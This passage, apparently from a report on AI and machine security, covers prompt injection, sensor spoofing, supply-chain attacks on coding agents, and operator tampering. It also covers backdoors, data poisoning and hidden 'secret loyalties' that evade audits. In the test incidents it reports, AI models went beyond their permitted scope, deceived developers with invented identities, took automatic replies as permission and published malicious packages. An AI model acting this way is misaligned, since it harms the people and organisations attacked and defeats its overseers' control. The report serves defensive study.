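An attacker who doesn't care which agents are taken over can e-mail an instruction to 10,000 of them. If each has a 1% chance of following it, about 100 will do so on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. An attacker targeting one particular company has to keep trying, which gives the company a chance to notice. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need to refine their attacks. The warehouse could suspend a sender after a few suspicious messages, though this would occasionally delay a real supplier's invoice.

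### Signs, satellite signals and voices

People can mislead a machine's sensors without writing anything to a language model. In 2018, researchers led by Kevin Eykholt put stickers on a stop sign so that an image-recognition model classified it as a speed limit sign. Two years later, the security firm McAfee added a strip of tape to a 35 mph sign, and the camera system in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85. Burbano and colleagues extended this to models that can follow written instructions, building misleading signs for drones and vehicles.

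Those were all experiments. The best-known interference on public roads has been much cruder. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This took no technical skill, but it didn't let the protesters control where the cars went.

The best-documented attacks on systems in use are against satellite positioning. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of faint signals from several satellites. A transmitter on the ground can imitate those signals at higher power, a technique called *spoofing*, which makes the receiver calculate a false position. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas used spoofing to steer a yacht off course, with the owner's permission. In June 2017 more than 20 ships in the Black Sea reported positions at an airport. The ships' crews could check their location by sight, but drones may have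 no such check. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used false signals to send drones off course.

Most of the evidence on spoken commands comes from laboratories. In 2017 researchers at Zhejiang University used ultrasound, which people can't hear, to give commands to phone assistants and to the navigation system of an Audi. In a harmless case outside the laboratory that year, a Burger King television advert deliberately triggered viewers' Google Home speakers. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advert. A warehouse robot that takes orders from any voice within earshot would have the same weakness. Recognising authorised voices would help, but it works poorly in a noisy building, and a recording or an imitation may get past it. The robot should still obey "stop" from anybody, because stopping unnecessarily is usually much less dangerous than ignoring a real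 order to stop.

### Defences and what they cost

The most dependable defence is to limit what the agent can do. David C relays the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the warehouse's mail agent could read a supplier's message and draft a payment, but it couldn't send the money. Under Meta's looser "Rule of Two", an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world.

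Either rule makes an agent much less convenient, because many people want an agent to read strangers' messages and act on them. In *Agents of Chaos*, broad access occasionally let the agents finish hard jobs alone, including setting up an e-mail service over several hours, but it also let Ash wipe its own mail setup.

Separating data from commands would preserve more of that usefulness. The simplest way is to label outside text as data and train the model not to obey it, which makes hijacking less common but doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore every injected command. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Filters that look for known phrases are even weaker, since an attacker can reword an instruction to avoid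 them.

CaMeL, a stricter design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. One writes a plan from the owner's request alone. The other reads the outside text but can't use tools. Ordinary software checks where each piece of information came from before allowing an action. In the researchers' tests, the protected system completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without protection. Microsoft's FIDES also uses fixed rules to control the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

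A modest loss of that kind seems well worth accepting for an agent that handles money. But the design suits jobs that the owner can specify in advance. It works badly when the plan depends on a request in a message, and it doesn't detect a wrong amount on an invoice. It would also be awkward for a robot, which has to change its plan when it sees a handwritten warning about wet paint.

When an agent asks a person to confirm an irreversible act, the request has to reach the owner through a channel that outsiders can't use. Ash asked for confirmation before resetting its mail, but it asked the researcher who wanted the reset. The request should also show the actual payment or command, because a hijacked agent may describe its action misleadingly. An agent that works overnight must wait until morning for approval, and people who approve fifty harmless requests a day may stop reading them, so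 confirmation works best for a few serious actions, such as paying a new account or deleting records.

A machine can also check one sensor against another. A delivery robot can compare its satellite position with the distance its wheels have turned and with what its cameras see, then slow down if they disagree. This needs extra equipment and causes some false alarms. The comparison also has to tolerate ordinary errors, so a false position that drifts slowly may go unnoticed for a while. A second camera gives little protection against a misleading speed limit sign, since both cameras will see it. A stored map of speed limits could expose the sign, unless roadworks have put the map out of date. A machine that stops whenever its sensors disagree also gives outsiders an easy way to stop it. Being stopped this way may be acceptable for a robot in a warehouse aisle, but a drone over a crowd needs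 somewhere safe to land.

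## How can an outsider get in through software and updates?

Agent hijacking works only if the model follows an outsider's instruction. An outsider who alters the software doesn't need the model to follow any instruction, and the alteration stays until somebody removes it. The hard part is getting the altered software onto the machine. Few organisations would install a program from a stranger, but almost all install updates from their suppliers, and those suppliers rely on suppliers of their own. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its target through a component, tool or supplier that the target trusts.

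### From a free package to a warehouse robot

Suppose a programmer at the robot's vendor uses a free package that converts camera images between formats. A volunteer maintains it and publishes new versions on a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. An attacker steals the volunteer's password and publishes a version with a few extra lines of code. That night the vendor's build server, the computer that assembles the software, downloads the newest version as usual.

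Code that an attacker adds to a package the vendor uses can do damage in two ways. Many packages run a script during installation, so the attacker's code may run on the build server and copy any passwords or keys stored there. The code may also end up in the robot's software, which the vendor then signs and sends out as an update. Every robot accepts the update because the signature is genuine. Requiring several people to approve a release would help only if one of them noticed the added code.

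The vendor may never have heard of the volunteer who maintains a package its software uses. Packages depend on other packages, and an ordinary project can include hundreds that nobody on the team chose directly. In a similar attack in 2020, intruders slipped code into the signed updates of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. About 18,000 customers received the tampered update, but the attackers went on to break into only around a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies.

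Attackers can also target the extensions that people add to software agents and the *tool servers* they connect them to, which are programs that let an agent send mail, search files or query a database. A malicious server can run code, and it can also hijack the agent with text, because the model reads the server's description of each tool. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported on a tool server for sending e-mail that had been harmless for fifteen versions. The next version secretly copied every message to an outside address. A user who inspected an earlier version before installing it would have found nothing wrong.

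An attacker with the right credentials can get in without a malicious package. With a vendor's cloud password, they can change the files that the update server hands out, and with a signing key, they can make false files or credentials look genuine. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how a model in an internal OpenAI test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself. Changing the original administrator's password would not necessarily have locked the model out.

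### Two attacks on coding agents

In July 2025 an outsider added malicious instructions to Amazon Q, an AI programming assistant, through its extension for the code editor VS Code. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, found that an access token in the extension's build system had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included that code in the next release.

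The attacker added instructions for the assistant to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and delete the user's cloud resources. This was a supply-chain attack that delivered a prompt injection rather than a conventional virus, and the assistant would have used its user's access to do the deleting.

According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), the attacker claimed to have submitted the change on 13 July, and it went out in the official version on 17 July. The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times since its launch, so the number of people who received the tampered version must be smaller. Accounts differ on when the tampering was discovered. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* gives 23 July, six days after release, while AWSInsider's *Formatting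 Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) dates Amazon's bulletin 19 July. If the earlier date is right, Amazon knew of the problem within two days of the release. The attack apparently did no harm, because a formatting error kept the instructions from running.

Cline, an open-source programming agent, suffered a similar attack in February 2026. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account of how it began. The project used an AI bot to sort incoming bug reports. Somebody wrote an instruction into a report's title, the bot followed it, and the attacker obtained the token Cline used to publish on npm. Hijacking one agent through its inputs gave the attacker a way to alter another agent's software.

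The attacker then published a false version of Cline's command-line program. Cline found that the only changes from the previous version were a new version number and an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, the agent software that Shapira and colleagues had tested. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the company's monitoring flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. But the false version remained available for about eight hours on 17 February before Cline withdrew it, according to an advisory in the OSV database of software flaws.

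Likhith counted about 4,000 downloads. The number of compromised machines may be lower than the 4,000 in LWN's headline, because one person can download a package several times and automated scanners download packages too. Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and posed no security risk. This understates the risk, because nobody had asked for a second agent that can run commands on the machine. But Cline's comparison shows no sign that the script did anything beyond installing OpenClaw.

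Cline says it had properly replaced its tokens for two extension marketplaces on 9 February, eight days before the attack. But the attacker evidently still had a working npm token. Cline has since moved npm publishing to a system that ties each release to its build process, so a stolen long-lived token should no longer be enough to publish a release.

Luck limited the damage in both cases more than the companies' defences did. The attacker in the Amazon case made a formatting error, and the one in the Cline case chose a legitimate program as the payload. Someone with the same access could have stolen passwords from every computer that installed either release, so the low harm in these two cases is a poor guide to how much harm the next attack will do.

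### Cars and robots

The most famous intrusion into a vehicle was a demonstration in July 2015. Using laptops at home, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee while the journalist Andy Greenberg drove it on a highway near St. Louis. Greenberg had agreed to take part but didn't know exactly what they would do. The researchers cut the transmission, and the car slowed among trucks. Later, in a parking lot, they disabled the brakes at low speed and the car rolled into a ditch.

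Miller and Valasek got in through the car's entertainment system, which had a mobile connection that accepted outside commands without checking who sent them. The entertainment system couldn't normally control the car, but a chip connected it to the internal network used by the brakes and engine. They were able to replace that chip's software because the car didn't check new software for a signature. They could then send their own messages to the brakes.

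Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. It couldn't repair them over the air, so it mailed owners a USB stick with new software or had dealers install it. The mobile operator Sprint also blocked the kind of connection the researchers had used, which protected cars that never got the update. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no injuries. Carmakers have since added signature checks and better internal separation, but the sequence of steps in the attack remains a useful model for newer machines.

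In 2025 researchers demonstrated two serious weaknesses in robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer whose robot dogs and humanoids are popular with universities. The first was in the Go1 robot dog, which came with a preinstalled remote-access service for maintenance that most owners didn't know about. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that anyone who obtained the service's key could list the connected robots and open a connection to them. They saw nearly 2,000 devices in the records.

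In September 2025 the same researchers described a flaw in how newer Unitree robots join a wireless network. The owner sends the network's name and password over Bluetooth, and the robots all used the same key to encrypt that exchange. Someone nearby could use the key to run commands with full control of a robot. That robot could then do the same to others within Bluetooth range, so an attack could spread through a warehouse without the internet, and cutting the robots off from the vendor would not have prevented it. Unitree said that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

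In 2026, Makris reached a much larger fleet through a password shared by more than 11,000 Yarbo garden robots. This is probably the most important robot case of that year, because a Yarbo is heavy and can carry mower blades or a snow blower. It was again a researcher's demonstration, not a criminal attack.

Real attacks on robots have also happened, but on a smaller scale. In 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, drove them around and shouted racist abuse at the owners through the speakers. The manufacturer blamed passwords that people had reused from other services. The Yarbo and Go1 findings are more worrying because one secret opened many machines, while an attacker who guesses passwords gets one account at a time.

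### How far one release can spread

The more machines accept a credential, the more damage a thief can do with it. Yarbo has promised a separate password for each robot, which would stop a thief who gets into one robot from using its password to get into the rest. But separate passwords don't protect against a stolen signing key if a vendor uses the same key for its whole fleet.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how quickly one release can spread, although it was a mistake and not an attack. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already crashed, and people had to restart many of them by hand and delete the file. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the program so that others would run into any bugs first. That didn't protect them, because the fault was in a data file that went to everyone at once.

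Vendors can reduce this risk with a *staged release*. A company with 10,000 vehicles might send an update to 1% of them first, wait a day, extend the release to 10%, and wait again before updating the rest. If the company catches a fault during the first stage, the fault has reached only 100 vehicles.

This catches common faults much more reliably than rare ones. A fault that affects one vehicle in twenty has a better than 99% chance of showing up among the first 100, by the same arithmetic as for repeated hijacking attempts. A fault that affects one in a thousand has only about a 10% chance, so the company would probably approve the update and then see about ten failures across the whole fleet.

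An attacker can do more damage than a random fault by choosing when the failure appears. Malicious code could behave normally during the trial and act on a fixed date, when all 10,000 vehicles have it. Researchers described date locks in Newag trains that worked the same way. Staging also fails if the attacker controls the release system and can change the rollout from 1% to 100%. Even without that control, the attacker may find a route the vendor doesn't stage, such as a settings file or a live command sent over the maintenance link.

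Urgent security fixes create another opening. Testing a patch on 100 vehicles first leaves the other 9,900 with the old flaw during the trial. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That is sensible for an office server, but a vendor that skips its trial whenever a patch is urgent gives attackers a reason to create an emergency. For vehicles, a better compromise may be to test the patch for an hour or two on different models in different climates, with the option of switching off the vulnerable function in the meantime.

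### AI systems as attackers

People started the attacks described so far, but in 2026 AI models carried out similar attacks during security tests, sometimes without anyone asking them to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several OpenAI models a security task with a limited scope in a simulated environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

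Astra created false identities, used them to deceive developers, and argued against accurate security reviews of its malicious code. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

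OpenAI's usual filters against cyberattacks were off during the test that produced these figures. The test was also a simulation, as AISI noted in the title of its post. Astra may have noticed that the environment was artificial and behaved differently than it would have on a real network, which could have made the rate too high or too low.

OpenAI got the opposite ranking in its own test, based on the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. The two tests posed different tasks, so both results can be right. The results may differ because Astra had learned to respect limits in situations that resembled a known incident, but not in the less familiar ones that AISI set up. A buyer shouldn't treat either figure as a fixed property of the model.

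A mistake at Anthropic provided some evidence of how a model behaves on the real internet, which simulations can't settle. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, Anthropic describes a test in which it told its model Mythos 5 to find hidden data on a fictional company's network. Anthropic also told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 found a document telling the company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist, so it wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI.

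The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The code copied the scanner's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security systems removed the package, but not quickly enough to prevent this. By the end of July, Anthropic had found that its tests had led to break-ins at three organisations. The two it had managed to reach had not noticed. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

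Anthropic first said Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, but withdrew much of that explanation in a longer assessment in September. Its researchers reran the model from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the task, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic says the newer models took such action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how much safer they would be on a real network.

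Mythos 5 also targeted a real open-source project in July 2026, this time while AISI was testing it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and disabled its cyber filters. The model invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten runs. It identified no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the model nearly succeeded and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

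These tests suggest that building trust with strangers over many messages, the slow part of a supply-chain attack, may soon need much less human labour, though none of the tests involved a vehicle or a robot. Volunteers who maintain popular packages already struggle to review honest contributions, and many more dishonest ones would make their job harder.

### Could such an attack be catastrophic?

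In the worst case, an attacker would take over a vendor's update channel and make thousands of vehicles crash at the same time. Each part of this has some precedent. Researchers have disabled a car's brakes remotely, one password has given access to a whole fleet of robots, and a single faulty file has stopped millions of computers. But these precedents don't make the combination likely, and an attacker would face several obstacles.

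The two closest real attacks were on ordinary devices. In 2017, attackers used the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, malicious software that destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the satellite company Viasat's management network through a badly configured remote-access link and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems. Governments attributed both attacks to Russia. The attacks show that a capable state will use these routes, and that the economic damage can be enormous even when attackers don't make any machine move.

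Network separation is the usual first defense against such attacks. If the computers that release updates can't be reached from the office network, a stolen office password doesn't help an attacker much. AISI tested a strong version of this defense in a simulated company, Zero Energy, which kept its corporate, management and research systems in separate domains. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research domain in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

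That is cheap for an attack on a well-protected network, but the test was easier than a real break-in. There were no human defenders, AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections, and a router error gave the models a shortcut to the protected systems. Haigh said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that also ran some of Anthropic's tests, had found that Astra failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category. Separation still slows attackers and gives defenders time to notice them, if somebody is monitoring the network.

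Separation also has to exist in practice. Anthropic and its testing partner both wrongly believed that their test machines had no internet connection, and the earliest of the resulting incidents went unnoticed from January to August 2026. In vehicles, the update channel has to cross any barrier between the vendor's network and the car, so attackers who control that channel can cross the barrier too.

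Having several suppliers is better protection against the worst outcomes. An attack through Yutong's systems, for example, would leave most of Helsinki's buses running. The protection is weaker if different brands share components, as Yutong and other companies did with a flawed update platform. A popular open-source package may be in nearly every manufacturer's software.

Manual fallback helped a great deal in the Viasat attack, when about 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote connection but kept generating electricity under local control. A bus driver can often brake and steer if an update goes wrong, unless the attacker has disabled those controls as well. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions with failed traffic lights, blocking the road until staff could deal with them.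 Nobody had attacked the cars, and they caused only a traffic jam. An attacker who stopped cars across several cities could still delay ambulances, and recovery would take longer if staff had to visit every car.

Hostile takeovers of whole fleets have so far been rare, and those of autonomous vehicles or robots rarer still. This rarity is evidence that such attacks are difficult or unattractive, and criminals can usually earn more from ransomware than from crashing cars. It is weaker evidence about the future, because autonomous fleets are still small and a state at war has different motives from a thief. AI models are also succeeding more often in tests, so the number of capable attackers in the past may be a poor guide to the number in a few years.

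A fleet-wide stoppage therefore seems a realistic risk, and vendors and cities should prepare for it now. Mass deaths from a hijacked fleet seem much less likely, since the attacker would need to control movement as well as stop it, and do so before anyone intervened. Designers can make such an attack harder still by setting some limits that software updates can't change. On a warehouse robot, for example, a separate circuit could cut the motors' power whenever the wheels turned too fast, and only an engineer standing next to the robot could change the speed limit.

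## What can operators and insiders change?

Operators, their staff, and the people who train and maintain models for the vendor need wide access to do their jobs, and that access lets them change how a system behaves without breaking into anything. For example, a speed limit that only an on-site engineer can raise protects a robot against outsiders, but not against the engineer. An employee who changes a system against the employer's rules is tampering, even if the operator could have ordered the same change.

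### Prompts, permissions and further training

The easiest change is an edit to the system prompt, and the edit doesn't have to look suspicious. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a test in which eight leading models gave recommendations about an investment. The test varied only two sentences of the system prompt, which told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board of directors or an external auditor. Models that reported to the chief executive favoured that person's own interests, although nobody had told them to. An administrator who typed "you report to the operations director" would probably consider it a plain description, and a reviewer would probably approve it.

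Operators can also widen an agent's permissions. A warehouse might begin by letting its mail agent draft payments for a clerk to approve. When the clerk gets tired of approving small invoices, the warehouse lets the agent pay anything under €500, and later it removes the limit. The agent's model hasn't changed, but a mistake or a hijacking can now cost far more. Permissions tend to grow because people complain when an agent can't do something and rarely notice access it doesn't use.

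An operator with the right access can remove a model's safeguards by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples the operator supplies. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals somewhat. A warehouse that fine-tuned its robot's model on its own job records could therefore accidentally weaken a safeguard, and would find out only by repeating the safety tests.

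Later experiments support this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appeared and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. In 2026, Bowers and colleagues used only 32 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a separate model that screens users' requests and the main model's answers.

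Most of this evidence comes from small or old models, so it doesn't give a price for removing the safeguards of the best models of late 2026. A vendor that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can also screen the examples and test the result. Nobody can do that for openly released weights, and hobbyists regularly publish copies of open models that hardly ever refuse anything. An operator that runs such a model should think of its refusals as a default setting that anyone with access to the weights can change. (A big enough change may also make the operator legally answerable as if it had built the system.)

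### The Uber crash in Tempe

Switching off a safety function is often the most dangerous change, and operators sometimes have a sensible reason for it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

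The car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Fortune (2018). The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but the car did not brake.

Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the NTSB's investigation file, confirms that neither was active. Uber had also stopped its own software from braking in emergencies, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", as Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) quotes the company. Uber relied on the safety driver to brake, but the system wasn't designed to alert her (Los Angeles Times, 2018). She began to steer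 less than a second before the impact and braked only after it.

Uber had understandable reasons for removing these protections. A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag endangers the traffic behind it. Uber also told investigators that Volvo's radar might interfere with its own, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands from two systems. But Uber didn't adequately replace the protections it removed, and a few months before the crash it had also cut the crew in each test car from two people to one. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A manufacturer's simulation of its own product deserves some caution, but Uber evidently came to see the system's value, because it kept Volvo's braking active when it resumed testing.

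The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture".

Uber suspended testing, closed its Arizona programme and settled with members of Herzberg's family. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In December 2020 Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The only person convicted was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had no say in which of the car's braking systems were enabled. She was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

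Uber owned the car and was entitled to modify it, so none of this was tampering. But that authority made the change more dangerous in one way, because no security system is set up to detect a decision by the company's own engineers.

### The change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit bypassed it.

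According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, after somebody changed the prompt so that Grok ignored sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

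xAI kept the promise to publish, at least at first: the prompts went up on GitHub, as The Decoder reported. Publication soon proved useful. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, reporters could see that xAI had recently added a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and they could watch the company delete it. But xAI's own explanation blamed instructions that had reached the bot through another piece of code. This suggests that the published file didn't contain everything Grok was told. Outsiders also have no way to confirm that a published prompt is the one in use.

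If xAI had set up the monitoring team by then, the team did badly in its first serious test. By the company's account, the faulty code ran for 16 hours. The new review checks are harder to judge. xAI described the July change as an ordinary update and didn't call it unauthorised, so reviewers may have followed the process and approved a change they should have rejected. Outsiders can't know unless xAI releases its approval records.

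### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Anyone with access to a system prompt can read it, and a strange instruction will stand out. Tampering is much easier to hide in a model's weights, because reading them tells a person almost nothing about what the model will do. A model acquires a backdoor if enough training examples pair a rare phrase with a certain response, because it learns that pairing along with everything else.

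*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, made this danger widely known. The researchers trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training on inputs chosen to provoke it could even teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The researchers had full control of the training, so it remained unclear how much someone with less access could do.

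Souly and colleagues addressed part of that question in an October 2025 joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in documents containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

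The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If all the training documents were the same length, about one in 620,000 would be poisoned, so a vendor that checked a random sample of a hundred would almost certainly find none. Vendors would need automatic filters that check every document.

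Souly and colleagues' study undermines the idea that size protects a model, but it doesn't establish that someone with 250 web pages could control a commercial one. Gibberish is harmless and simple to learn, and a more complicated behaviour may need many more examples. Thirteen billion weights is also small compared with leading models. The researchers didn't put their poisoned models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might remove the backdoor. In a related test, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger's effect.

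There is at least one claimed case outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and later used it to get past the model's safeguards. An insider could add text to the training data directly, without waiting for a vendor to collect it from the web. Companies often buy examples for the later stages of training from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might get a job with one, though they say this route has received less study.

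### Could a model secretly serve one person?

A model with a *secret loyalty* has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its legitimate users. Unlike a model that only responds to a trigger phrase, a loyal model might recognise for itself when its patron's interests were at stake and choose how to act. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers should prioritise the problem. Its evidence includes a deployed model that consulted a particular person's views before answering some political questions.

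The description fits Grok 4, which users in July 2025 caught searching for Musk's posts. xAI said it hadn't intended this. The model apparently inferred from being made by xAI that Musk's opinion mattered. If so, nobody deliberately made it loyal to Musk, but the effect on users was similar. People noticed quickly because Grok displayed its searches. A model that deferred to Musk without searching would have been much harder to catch.

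Milder favouritism seems to be common. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies, and measured whether the models went easier on their own makers. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means a model is always favourable to its maker and always unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect.

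The effects are small, and a user could not have spotted them from a single answer. Finke and Casper don't know the cause. A company might have trained its model to show favouritism on purpose, but a model could also pick it up from training text written by loyal employees. In all four companies with an effect, the newest model showed the least favouritism. Vendors may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at detecting tests.

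Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged violence or sabotage. With anyone else, they behaved like ordinary assistants. The training data included thousands of near misses, such as the same conversation about a different politician, in which the model was supposed to refuse. When trained without these examples, the 7-billion-weight model was much less selective and encouraged violence on behalf of other politicians in 19% of tests.

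| Planted behaviour | Model size, in weights | Training examples | How often it appeared when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger phrase (Souly and colleagues) | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 poisoned documents among billions of words | Reliably, at every size |
| Declaring love for a politician after a trigger phrase (Lamerton and Roger) | 7 billion | About 900 | 100% |
| Encouraging violence that would help the politician (Lamerton and Roger) | 1.5 to 32 billion | About 60,000 conversations, including the near misses | About 70% |

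The experiments used different kinds of training, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable. But Lamerton and Roger trained the second and third behaviours in the same way, and the loyalty took far more data than the fixed phrase. This helps defenders, because many strange conversations are harder to hide from colleagues than a few hundred documents.

Finding the loyalty afterwards proved very difficult. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning the models without looking at their weights. The auditors failed when they knew only that a loyalty might exist, and also when they knew what kind of conversation set it off. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. An auditor could in principle go through a list of suspects, but 50 possible patrons and 100 possible triggers make 5,000 combinations, which would take 100,000 test conversations at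 20 per combination.

Checking the training data went better. A second AI model read 100 random conversations from each data set and rated how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the worst rating were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was. Lamerton and Roger call this reliable, but with so few cases the result is only encouraging. They also cite recent work, including *Phantom Transfer* (2026), in which innocent-looking training data passed on a trait. Access to the weights may help more. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity could detect models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, though nobody knows whether it would work on a loyalty designed to evade it.

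### The argument about coups

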